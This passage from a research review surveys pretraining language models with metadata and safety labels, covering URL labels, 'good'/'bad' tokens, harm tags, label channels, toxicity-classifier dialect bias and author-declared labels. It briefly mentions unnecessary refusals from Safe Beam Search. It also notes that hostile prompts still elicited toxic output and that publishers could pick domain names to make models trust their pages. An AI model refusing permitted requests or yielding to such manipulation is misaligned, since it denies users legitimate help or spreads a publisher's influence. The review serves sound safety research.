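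Fan and colleagues had the models continue 50 prompts on health and 50 on history. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The table gives the ratings for the models trained with each label, and for a standard model with the same label amplified. All amplified scores use $\gamma = 1.5$, which Fan and colleagues chose by comparing ratings at several settings.

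| Prompts | Label | Trained with label: none given | Trained with label: given | Trained with label: amplified | Standard model: amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | medicalxpress.com | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 8.12 |
| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| Health | Quality score 5 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History | britannica.com | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 6.04 |
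| History | Quality score 5 | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Topic and format labels gave the highest ratings on both subjects and the largest advantage over the standard model, at 1.41 points for health and 1.11 for history. For history prompts, the quality score worked worse on the model trained with it than on the standard model, which had never trained on such scores.

The smaller differences are unreliable. A standard model without a label should get the same rating whichever label the experiment tests, but its three ratings range from 7.75 to 8.37 for health and from 4.88 to 5.52 for history. The quality score's deficit of 0.59 points and the Britannica address's advantage are both within that spread. The advantages of the topic and format labels are about twice as large as the spread.

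Giving the model a label without amplifying it changed the ratings very little, so most of the improvement came from amplifying it with guidance. The ratings measured whether the writing was good and on the right subject, which favors labels that name the prompt's subject. A full test of steerability would also measure whether a continuation had the requested format and whether its other properties stayed the same.

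Strong guidance can make a model follow its labels so closely that it writes something false. Fan and colleagues asked a model to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with labels for fashion and a personal blog. At $\gamma = 1$, the model gave a political reason and then turned to Roman clothing. At $\gamma = 2$, it wrote that Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup", and at $\gamma = 4$ because "he wore too much jewelry".

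Giving the model a trustworthy source's address also failed to make its text accurate. The model wrote that Paris is the largest city in Europe when given the address of the *New York Times*. When given the address of a medical news site, it wrote that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris, although they were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg, respectively. These are single examples from a small model, but they are a reason to test whether text is true separately from whether it resembles a trustworthy source.

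### Granularity instead of origin

The comparison between addresses and classifiers' labels did not control for level of detail. An address can take a practically unlimited number of values, while the rounded quality score had three, so the address might have worked better because it was more detailed, whatever its origin. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues added more detailed versions of the inferred labels to the same experiment. They kept one more digit of the quality score and used a language model to write free-form descriptions of each document's topic and format.

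| Label before the text | Origin | Possible values | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 46.7 |
| Full address | Recorded | Unlimited | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | Inferred | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, with one more digit | Inferred | About 25 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | Inferred | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | Inferred | Unlimited | 47.3 |
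| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | None | 1 | 47.1 |

With the detailed quality score, the model matched the standard model's final result after 60 billion tokens, the same saving as with addresses. Free descriptions of topic and format saved 20 billion tokens. Less detailed versions of both labels had saved none, so most of the apparent advantage of addresses over inferred labels came from the addresses being more detailed. Free descriptions had also worked in Gao and colleagues' experiment at a different laboratory.

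The remaining gap of 0.4 points between the address and the best inferred labels may reflect information that only the address contains, or it may be noise. Fan and colleagues averaged three runs for each label that did better than standard training, but the standard model's score appears to come from a single run.

Extra detail improved each kind of label, but the number of possible values does not predict which kind will be useful. A quality score with about 25 values helped, while labels with 576 combinations of topic and format did not.

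Adding the same blank tokens to every document raised the average by 0.4 points, even though the tokens contained no information about any document. Fan and colleagues found that the model attended to the tokens differently in high-quality and low-quality documents, and they suggest that it used them to keep track of quality it had inferred. A similar gain from a real label is therefore weak evidence that the label's content mattered.

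Splitting the address into parts showed that training loss can be misleading. When a model was given only the part after the domain name, its loss fell almost as rapidly as with the full address, because it could copy words from that part. But it averaged only 46.9 on the tests, compared with 47.2 for the domain name alone and 47.7 for the full address.

The ranking of the labels changed when they came after the text and the model had to predict them. Free-form descriptions of topic and format averaged 47.3, the rounded quality score 47.1 and the full address 46.8, possibly because a model can work out a page's topic by understanding the page, while much of an address is arbitrary. Predicting a label from outside the text may therefore teach the model little, even if seeing that label before the text helps. Fan and colleagues did not test steering with any of the new labels.

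### Labels for the place of publication

The right answer to a question can depend on where the person asking it lives. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model trained on text from both countries may give everyone the same answer. *MAPLE* tests whether labels for the place of publication reduce this problem. It compares models trained on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the source address, country and continent before each article.

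To measure the effect, the researchers built 1,700 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair have the same wording, but the prompts name different countries and the correct answers differ. A model passes if it prefers each country's answer when the prompt names that country. Both models in the main comparison received the country in the prompt, so the only difference was whether their training documents had labels.

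With 1 billion parameters, the model trained without labels switched its answer correctly in 6.0% of pairs, and the model trained with labels did so in 7.8%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Training with labels improved steering at both sizes, but increasing the model's size improved it far more. A model trained without labels can already make some use of a country named in its prompt, so experiments that leave the label out of that model's prompt overstate what training with labels adds.

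That problem affects some of the study's other results. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose by 9.2 points for the larger model, and its predictions of opinions and social norms in different countries also improved. In those comparisons, only the model trained with labels received them in its prompts, so the gains combine the effect of training with the effect of stating the country in the prompt.

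With the address alone, the model predicted new articles almost as well as with the address, country and continent together. Country and continent labels helped less by themselves and added little to the address. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, and an address also identifies the news outlet. This fits the finding that more detailed labels help more, although all three labels in this study come from the record, not from a classifier.

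When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, predictions of articles from that continent became worse with or without labels. The models had no cooldown, and in a check with a second network design, this hurt predictions of articles without labels. On those articles, the model trained with labels had a perplexity of 10.45, compared with 9.97 for the model trained without them. On articles with labels, the model trained with labels did better, at 9.33 against 9.85.

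### Metadata in a large released model

The models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. The released model in *Step 3.5 Flash* has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on more than 17 trillion tokens. Its developers at the Chinese company StepFun put descriptions before each training example and cite Gao and colleagues' line of research as the reason.

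The method is therefore practical at this scale, but its benefit there is unknown. The pretraining ablations compare attention mechanisms and ways of filtering data, and none of them removes the descriptions. There is no matching run without labels, so neither the model's strong test results nor its loss curve can show how much the labels helped, if they helped at all.

These labels also have mixed origins. A document's source is recorded, but its domain may well be inferred, because StepFun's web crawler sorts pages with a model adapted from WebOrganizer, the same family of classifiers that supplied Fan and colleagues' topics and formats. StepFun also rates web pages with six automatic scorers, but it uses the ratings to discard the lower tiers, not as labels.

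### Results by origin of the label

The experiments use different data and tests, so the table compares each label with standard training in the same study.

| Study | Label | Origin | Effect on learning | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Domain name | Recorded | Saved 33% of the data | Small gain on tests; lower toxicity with Wikipedia's address |
| Gao and colleagues | Random string for each site | Recorded, without meaning | Same as domain name | Not tested |
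| Gao and colleagues | Free topic phrase | Inferred | About the same as domain name | Not tested |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2025 | Full address | Recorded | Saved 40% | Moderate, with guidance |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2025 | Topic and format from fixed lists | Inferred | None | Strongest, with guidance |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2025 | Rounded quality score | Inferred | None | Inconsistent |
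| Fan and colleagues, November 2025 | Detailed quality score | Inferred | Saved 40% | Not tested |
| Fan and colleagues, November 2025 | Free topic and format | Inferred | Saved 20% | Not tested |
| *MAPLE* | Address, country and continent | Recorded | Lower perplexity | 1.7 to 2.8 points more correct switches |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Content type, language, domain and source | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown |

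In these results, topics and formats from fixed lists steered the model best but did not reduce the amount of training data needed. Random strings reduced it as much as real addresses did, but they would be nearly useless to a person writing a prompt. A simple intent label, with values such as "inform" and "joke", resembles the fixed lists, so it would probably not make training faster. It could be a good control, though, because a user can understand it and a model can learn each value from a great many documents.

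### Why an address is a weak stand-in for declared intent

An address identifies where a text appeared, but many sites publish texts with different purposes. Among the 50 most common sites in DCLM, the address fanfiction.net comes close to a declaration of intent, because nearly everything on the site is fiction. The *Guardian* publishes news reports, opinion columns and humour under one domain name, and a newspaper may also publish advertisements written to look like articles. A statement from the author would be most useful in these cases, because the domain name doesn't distinguish one kind of text from another.

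The rest of the address sometimes helps, for instance when it contains the word "opinion". But publishers use such words inconsistently, so a model would have to learn each site's habits, often from few documents. In DCLM, the most common 2% of sites supply 65% of the documents, and each of the remaining sites supplies about 100 or fewer. An intent label would have the same few values on every site, so the model could learn what "satire" means from all sites together.

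Addresses also combine several properties that a user may want to control separately. Using Wikipedia's address to get low toxicity also brings in an encyclopedia's subjects, tone and layout. Fan and colleagues' separate labels for topic and format avoid some of this, and a label for intent alone should avoid more, unless it is strongly tied to certain subjects. If nearly all the texts labelled "persuade" were about politics, a request for persuasion could still produce political text.

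The last difference is that a crawler can confirm which domain a page came from, but not whether its author meant to inform. The publishers in these collections also chose their domain names mainly to attract readers, before they had any reason to think about how a language model would use them. But checking the domain offers limited protection against dishonest publishers, because anyone can register a name. Gao and colleagues' model gave somewhat better answers after invented addresses that sounded like quiz sites, and a publisher who wanted a model to rely on its pages could register a similar name.

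## Pretraining experiments with quality, toxicity and harm labels made by classifiers

Wikipedia's address made Gao and colleagues' models less toxic, but it also made them produce encyclopedia articles. Researchers have also labeled unwanted properties more directly, using classifiers that mark text as toxic, harmful or badly written. These experiments provide the best evidence on value adherence. Because all their labels are inferred, the results can show that labels for values work, but not whether authors' own labels would work better.

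### Conditional training with "good" and "bad" tokens

Later experiments build on work that Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. Their method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code according to an automatic score. They left a random 1% of segments without a token, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

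They tried this on three tasks.

| Task | Scorer | A segment is "bad" if |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic language | Detoxify, the classifier that Gao and colleagues used for grading | Its probability of toxicity exceeds 0.00056 |
| Protecting privacy | Scrubadub, a program that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | It contains any such detail |
| Writing tidy code | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against the Python style guide | It breaks any rule |

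Bayes' rule shows what the "good" token should do. For a segment $x$,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

A segment that the scorer would reject has $p(\text{good} \mid x) = 0$, so an ideal model never writes it after a "good" token. The other segments keep their relative probabilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a language model on evidence about what people prefer.

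The standard model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model, about 13 times lower. The latter score was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. Conditionally trained models also behaved better than standard ones when prompts tried to provoke toxic text or personal details, though sufficiently hostile prompts still produced bad output. The scorer that made the labels also graded the output, which may overstate the improvement.

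### Labelling compared with filtering and later fine-tuning

If labels serve only to keep bad text out of the output, a developer could instead delete that text from the training data. Korbak and colleagues tested this by discarding the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest until the model had read the same number of tokens. Filtering came second on toxicity and beat labelling on code style.

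However, filtering reduced general ability more. As a rough measure of ability, Korbak and colleagues calculated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. On privacy and code, the filtered models diverged the most of all the models tested. A model trained on labelled text can still learn facts and grammar from rude sentences that filtering would remove.

Labelling barely reduced performance on ordinary language tasks. Conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the privacy model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the standard model in both cases. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

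Code was the exception, because conditional training did worse than standard training, and no better than filtering, on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work. The labels in that task marked untidy lines, which can still be correct. A developer who uses labels for one quality should therefore check that the model does not get worse in other ways.

The usual alternative to both methods is to train on unlabelled text and then correct the model's behaviour in a shorter stage called fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues took partly trained standard models and introduced labels for only the last half or the last tenth of the data. On the privacy task, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The toxicity scores followed the same order.

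Part of this gap may come from the switch to the new tokens. When the two tokens were added to the vocabulary late, the models temporarily got worse at both the task and general prediction. Recovery took about 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run, which was only about 330 million tokens long.

The models in these experiments had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Google then used the idea in PaLM 2, a large model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that PaLM 2 achieved good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. The method did not replace fine-tuning, though. In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues wrote that developers still leave alignment and control to the last 1% of training tokens or to adjustments made while the model is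 running.

### A harm tag that the model learns to predict

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues trained the model to detect when harmful text is coming and then steered it away from that text, whereas users of Korbak and colleagues' model ask for good text.

The researchers first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). In segments scored as unsafe, they inserted a special token, or tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. The number of tags equaled 5% of the segment's length, so a segment of 1,000 tokens received about 50. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Safe text never contains the tag, so the model learns to expect it only in harmful text.

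This turns the language model into its own classifier. At any point in a reply, the probability it gives to the tag as the next token is an estimate of how harmful the text has become. Maini and colleagues use this estimate in Safe Beam Search, which keeps several partly written replies and extends each by one token in several ways. It then discards the half of these candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest.

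Suppose it is choosing two of these four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability that a tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6% | Discarded |
| B | 30% | 1% | Kept |
| C | 20% | 4% | Discarded |
| D | 10% | 0.5% | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. Safe Beam Search compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless, which could make ordinary answers worse. Maini and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but elsewhere they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

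### How much the tag contributed

Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

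Their main measure is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, taken after each of two later stages of training. The first stage taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and all the models then refused nearly everything they should have. The second stage trained them on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, but the standard model lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A classifier that was not used for the labelling judged the replies, so this test does not share the weakness of Korbak and colleagues' scores.

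| Pretraining data | Harmful requests carried out | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With the harm tag and Safe Beam Search added | About 8% | About −12 |

The tag and the search together reduced failures more than any other single step, cutting those that remained by more than half. However, the rewritten data accounts for more of the total improvement, so the drop in harmful replies from 38.8% to 8% was not due to labelling alone.

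Filtering alone made the model worse by this measure, although it had worked well for Korbak and colleagues. The two tests measure different things. A model trained on few insults will rarely write one unprompted, but it may also fail to recognize a harmful request because its training data contained few examples of harm.

Even the 12-point reduction may not be due to the label alone, because the 8% figure appears to include Safe Beam Search. Maini and colleagues give no figure for a tagged model with ordinary decoding. They also report no run that used the tag on plain web text without the rewritten material, where the benefit could be larger or smaller.

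They do compare tagging in pretraining with tagging only in the instruction stage, which left the failure rate at about 30%, and they conclude that the label has to be present from the start. But the model tagged late had "standard pretraining", which probably means it also lacked the rewritten data. That data had already brought the rate down to 20% without any tag. If so, late tagging lowered the rate by about 9 points from the unfiltered model's 38.8%, not much less than the 12 points from early tagging. Korbak and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for starting early, because their runs used the same documents in the same order.

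General ability barely changed. Across nine benchmarks, the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with all the rewritten data averaged 42.9%. But on the mathematics benchmark, the score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. These results do not include the tagged model.

### Hundreds of inferred labels in a separate channel

A developer who trains with "good" and "bad" tokens has to decide what counts as good before training begins. Anyone who later wants to control a different property must train again. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this with the Mancelle models, which have a vocabulary of labels broad enough to describe almost any text.

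Castillo and colleagues obtained the labels from Gemma, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters. A program called a sparse autoencoder had already split Gemma's internal state into 65,536 features, each active on certain kinds of text. Another language model read descriptions and examples of the features and rejected those without a consistent meaning, which left 16,261. The researchers checked 150 of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 80%. They then merged similar features and selected 844 groups that together covered the training text well.

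During training, each segment's label lists some of the groups that are active in it and some that are not. The model receives this list through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. When no one supplies a label, the model predicts the active groups for its next segment and uses that prediction instead. A user steers the model by replacing part or all of the prediction.

Castillo and colleagues also made the text harder to predict by replacing the next segment with one from elsewhere at 15% of the boundaries between segments. The preceding text then revealed little about the next segment, so the label was more useful for predicting it. In a trial with a 400-million-parameter model, this raised the strongest steering by 12.2% without making the output less fluent.

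In the steering test, the models were asked to answer ordinary questions and include an unrelated concept, such as rental services or ecological interactions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The table gives the average scores for 100 concepts.

| Model | How it receives the concept | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
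|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Label channel, set from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Label channel, set from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on steered answers | Instruction in the prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
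| Mancelle-400M | Label channel, set from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Matched 399M model | Instruction in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Matched 399M model | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |

The language model's ratings are approximate. Human raters gave exactly the same concept score as the model 60% of the time, and the same score as each other 54% of the time. On fluency, their scores matched the model's only 42% of the time.

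In the matched comparison at 400 million parameters, the model with the label channel had a concept score of 1.51, far above the best usable score without it. Another method scored 1.43, but its output was incoherent, with a fluency score of 0.05. The comparison model lacked both the labels and the separate channel, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

Among the larger models, the best steering came from fine-tuning rather than from labels in pretraining. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on about 361,000 answers that a language model had written around given concepts, with the concept stated in each prompt. Pythia then scored 1.61, compared with 1.31 for Mancelle, which had also trained on those answers, through its own channel. They point out that this test favours Pythia, because its instructions took the same form in training and testing. They did not fine-tune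 the matched 399-million-parameter model in this way, and doing so might have closed much of the gap in that comparison.

The advantage of the separate channel lies in robustness, since hostile prompts weakened Mancelle's steering much less than that of the fine-tuned Pythia.

These tests measure steerability more than value adherence, because the example concepts are subjects, not standards of behaviour. The relevance score also does not measure whether an answer is correct. For example, when Mancelle was asked why Kobe beef is expensive, with the label for loans and mortgages at full strength, it wrote that the beef is "classified under high-risk, high-frequency trading assets". One-sentence descriptions that told the model to avoid a concept made it write about that concept more.

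### Weaker benchmarks and what the labels reveal

Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than Pythia on general benchmarks. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. On HumanEval, it scored 14.0% and Pythia scored 15.2%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to training on a small dataset for nearly ten passes.

At 400 million parameters, Mancelle scored 1.2% on HumanEval, while the matched model scored 10.4%. Both drew on the same documents and trained for the same number of steps, so repetition cannot explain the gap. On a summary of six benchmarks, adjusted for guessing, Mancelle scored 0.154 and the matched model 0.221. Even a control with only 286 million parameters, which lacked the label network but was otherwise the same, scored 0.213. The label channel therefore seems to lower a small model's performance. The effect may be weaker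 in larger models, since the gap is smaller at 3 billion parameters, but there is no matched control at that size to confirm it.

One likely cause is that Mancelle is trained with true labels but then has to use labels it predicts itself. Castillo and colleagues measured how much the true labels reveal by giving an earlier version of the model labels computed from the correct answers. It scored 92% on MMLU, so a list of active groups can contain most of the information in the next segment.

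An author's label such as "satire" contains only a few bits, so Mancelle's strong steering doesn't show that simple intent labels would steer as strongly. Korbak and colleagues' two tokens are a closer comparison, because each label contains at most one bit and still changed the output greatly.

### Errors in labels for harm

Harm classifiers make many mistakes, and the mistakes depend on the tool. Maini and colleagues compared several on web text that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had scored for harm. Of the text that scored 1 or more, a word-list filter used to build a popular text collection caught 3%. Llama Guard, a language model built to detect unsafe content, caught 10%. The combination that Maini and colleagues chose caught 95%, but it caught only 75% of the more serious text that scored 3 or more.

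They reached 95% by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, which also marks more harmless text as unsafe. That is a sensible choice for a filter but less clearly so for a label, because the model then learns to associate the tag with harmless text too.

Some of the classifiers they rejected show how such errors arise. One gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The article had opened with a joke about the sun as a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". A smaller model marked a page of Christmas worksheets for young children as illegal activity. The article's author could have prevented the first error by declaring the joke.

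Other errors come from the definition of harm. The scoring instructions give 3 points for brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime, whatever the purpose of the text, so a page that tries to prevent suicide could get the same score as one that treats it lightly. Maini and colleagues also estimate how much harmful content a dataset contains by counting certain phrases, including "suicide hotline". A label for purpose would separate these two kinds of page if authors declared it honestly. The reference scores would not reveal this problem, because a language model produced them by following the same instructions.

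### Dialect and toxicity labels

The best-documented error concerns African American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. All five classifiers marked tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

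The labels that people assign are one source of the problem. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that in one collection, 98% of the tweets in African American English were labelled toxic, compared with 80% of those in standard English. The two groups of tweets could differ in content, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. Stronger evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Since the tweet's wording was the same, part of the original rating came from the reader. In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less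 likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Korbak and colleagues' labels came from Detoxify, a tool of the same kind. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Detoxify and several other tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, and found that most of the tools were biased against expressions from African American English.

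In a system that hides toxic comments, the consequence is that it suppresses Black authors more often, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out. In pretraining, the error becomes part of what "good" means. Suppose 2% of harmless sentences are in African American English, and the classifier marks 40% of these as "bad" but only 20% of other harmless sentences. The dialect's share of the harmless sentences labelled "good" is then

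$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.8} \approx 1.5\%$$

The dialect makes up 3.9% of the harmless sentences labelled "bad". A model that learns these labels accurately will write the dialect less often when a user asks for good text. A strict threshold can make this worse by labelling many harmless sentences "bad". One reason Korbak and colleagues give for not filtering is that it may amplify social biases. Conditional training keeps the rejected sentences in the training data, but it still discourages the model from writing similar ones.

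Better classifiers can reduce the error. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) trained a toxicity classifier while penalizing it for using signs of dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer texts in African American English and was almost as good at detecting hate speech. This suggests that much of the missing information is in the text, and that the original classifiers failed to use it properly. A program can also estimate a tweet's likely dialect from its text, which is the information the annotators were given. Declared labels have a smaller advantage over a classifier corrected in this way. They would still help when the same words can be an insult or a joke between friends, but a writer who means to insult someone has little reason to label the text as an insult.

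### The cost of labelling a corpus

Inferred labels require a second model to process the training data. Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little computation, because the scoring model can be much smaller than the model being trained. In their toxicity experiment, though, the two models were the same size. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about two calculations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it, so their scoring would have taken about a third as much computation as the training.

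Scoring can take more computation when accuracy matters. One of Maini and colleagues' two scorers has 7 billion parameters, about four times as many as the model they trained. By the same rule, scoring every token once with it would take about 1.4 times as much computation as one pass of training.

Labelling takes a smaller share of the computing budget when the labelled data is reused or the main model is larger. Castillo and colleagues labelled a small dataset once and trained on it many times, so labelling took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget, far below their estimate for a single pass. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and a 200-billion-parameter main model that uses all its parameters for every token, labelling would add only about 1% to the computation.

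Detailed labels also take up storage, and Mancelle-3B's compressed dataset is 2.7 terabytes. A "good" or "bad" token adds almost nothing to a dataset's size. Declared labels would be just as small and would need no scorer, but they exist only where authors have supplied them, while a classifier can label text that developers have already collected.

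## Annotation studies comparing authors' labels with other people's and models' guesses

A classifier can label any document, but only the author can confirm whether it judged their purpose correctly. Researchers have asked authors about sarcasm, emotions and disturbing content, and compared their answers with the guesses of other people and of models. By the data-processing inequality, a guess based on the text can contain no more information about the author's intent than the text does, and these studies measure how much of that information readers recover.

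### Sarcasm as meant and as perceived

Most collections of sarcastic text take their labels from hashtags or annotators. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) got labels from the writers themselves by asking Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three other tweets from their own accounts. Each user also explained the sarcasm and rewrote the sarcastic tweet to make the same point plainly. One user, who had called staring into the fridge without choosing any food "a cool way to diet", explained that the tweet made fun of indecision.

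For 459 of the tweets, three other people judged whether each was sarcastic, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority view.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant as sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Not meant as sarcasm | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their authors meant as sarcasm. Of the 111 tweets they took for sarcasm, 50 were not meant that way. Precision, the share of the readers' "sarcastic" labels that were right, is 61/111, or 0.550. Recall, the share of the sarcastic tweets that readers found, is 61/87, or 0.701. The F1 score combines the two:

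$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.550 \times 0.701}{0.550 + 0.701} = 0.616$$

The readers were right about 83% of all the tweets. Someone who called every tweet sincere would have been right about 81%.

Sarcasm made up 19% of this sample because of how Oprea and Magdy collected it, but it is probably much rarer in most web text. If 1% of texts were sarcastic and readers made errors at the same rates, only about 5% of the texts they labelled sarcastic would be meant that way. If authors ticked "sarcastic" by mistake on 1% of the sincere texts in the same collection, about half of their "sarcastic" labels would be false.

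Sarcasm detectors did worse than people. Oprea and Magdy tested several designs that had reached F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older collections. On the authors' labels, the best score was 0.364, while labeling every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.319. The rarity of sarcasm does not explain the drop, because one design had scored 0.788 on Reddit comments, where sarcasm was about as rare. These were small networks that predate current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a classifier could do today. The drop still suggests that the older collections contained more obvious sarcasm.

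Some of the older labels also came from authors, who had added "#sarcasm" to a tweet or "/s" to a Reddit comment. But none of the sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm had such a hashtag, so a developer who relied on voluntary tags would label a lot of sarcasm as sincere. Tags can also appear in sincere text, as when someone writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" In one older collection, annotators who saw tweets without their sarcasm hashtags judged 58% of the tagged ones to be sincere. Those cases probably include both misused tags and sarcasm that the annotators missed.

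Oprea and Magdy had a trained linguist read the authors' explanations and reject any that were unclear or unjustified. Users submitted 1,236 tweets as sarcastic, and 777 remained after all the checks. Only one of the 3,708 other tweets was removed, so the linguist probably made most of the rejections. Over a third of the authors' claims of sarcasm therefore failed a check by someone else, and the F1 score of 0.616 compares readers' labels with the authors' labels that passed. A project that collected labels from millions of authors could not check each one this way.

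Adding annotators can make a label more stable without making it match the author's meaning. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) raised the number of annotators for some replies in online arguments from 5–7 to 25. None of the first six annotators called the reply "And this is a bad thing?" sarcastic, but about half of the 25 did. They suggest that the writer may have been ambiguous on purpose. If so, the writer would need a third option besides "sarcastic" and "sincere" to label the reply honestly.

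### Questions put to authors as they write

People may misremember what they meant by an old post. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking users of a commercial chatbot about messages they had just sent. A language model wrote each question and its four possible answers. One user who had asked about dyeing hair with coffee had to say how they felt about the possible smell: frustrated, a bit annoyed, neutral, or wanting to avoid it.

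The comparison covered 1,962 of these questions, answered by 327 users. Three workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and three language models guessed the user's answer to each question after reading the conversation. Three "experts", whom the researchers had chosen and briefed, did the same for a sample of 300 questions.

| Source of the guess | Matched the author | Matched when all three guesses agreed | Share of questions on which all three agreed |
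|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | | |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 33% | 37% | 13% |
| Experts | 42–43% | 63% | 15% |
| Language models | 42–43% | 51% | 38% |

The paper's table and text swap the figures for experts and language models (42.33% and 42.76%), but the difference is too small to matter.

The language models agreed with one another far more often than the experts did, but were no more accurate overall. Two of the three were Llama models, so they may interpret text in similar ways. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their guesses match the author's own labels.

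Some of the mismatch comes from questions whose answers can overlap. A user can be a bit annoyed by a smell and also want to avoid it, so a guesser could understand the user well and still pick the answer the user didn't.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the users' own answers were more than noise. They had a language model predict a user's answer to one question after showing it five other questions put to the same user, with answers from either the user or one of the groups of guessers. The table shows how often the model predicted correctly.

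| Predicting model | User's own earlier answers | Language models' guesses | Experts' guesses | Mechanical Turk workers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 46.2% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.9% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 40.8% |

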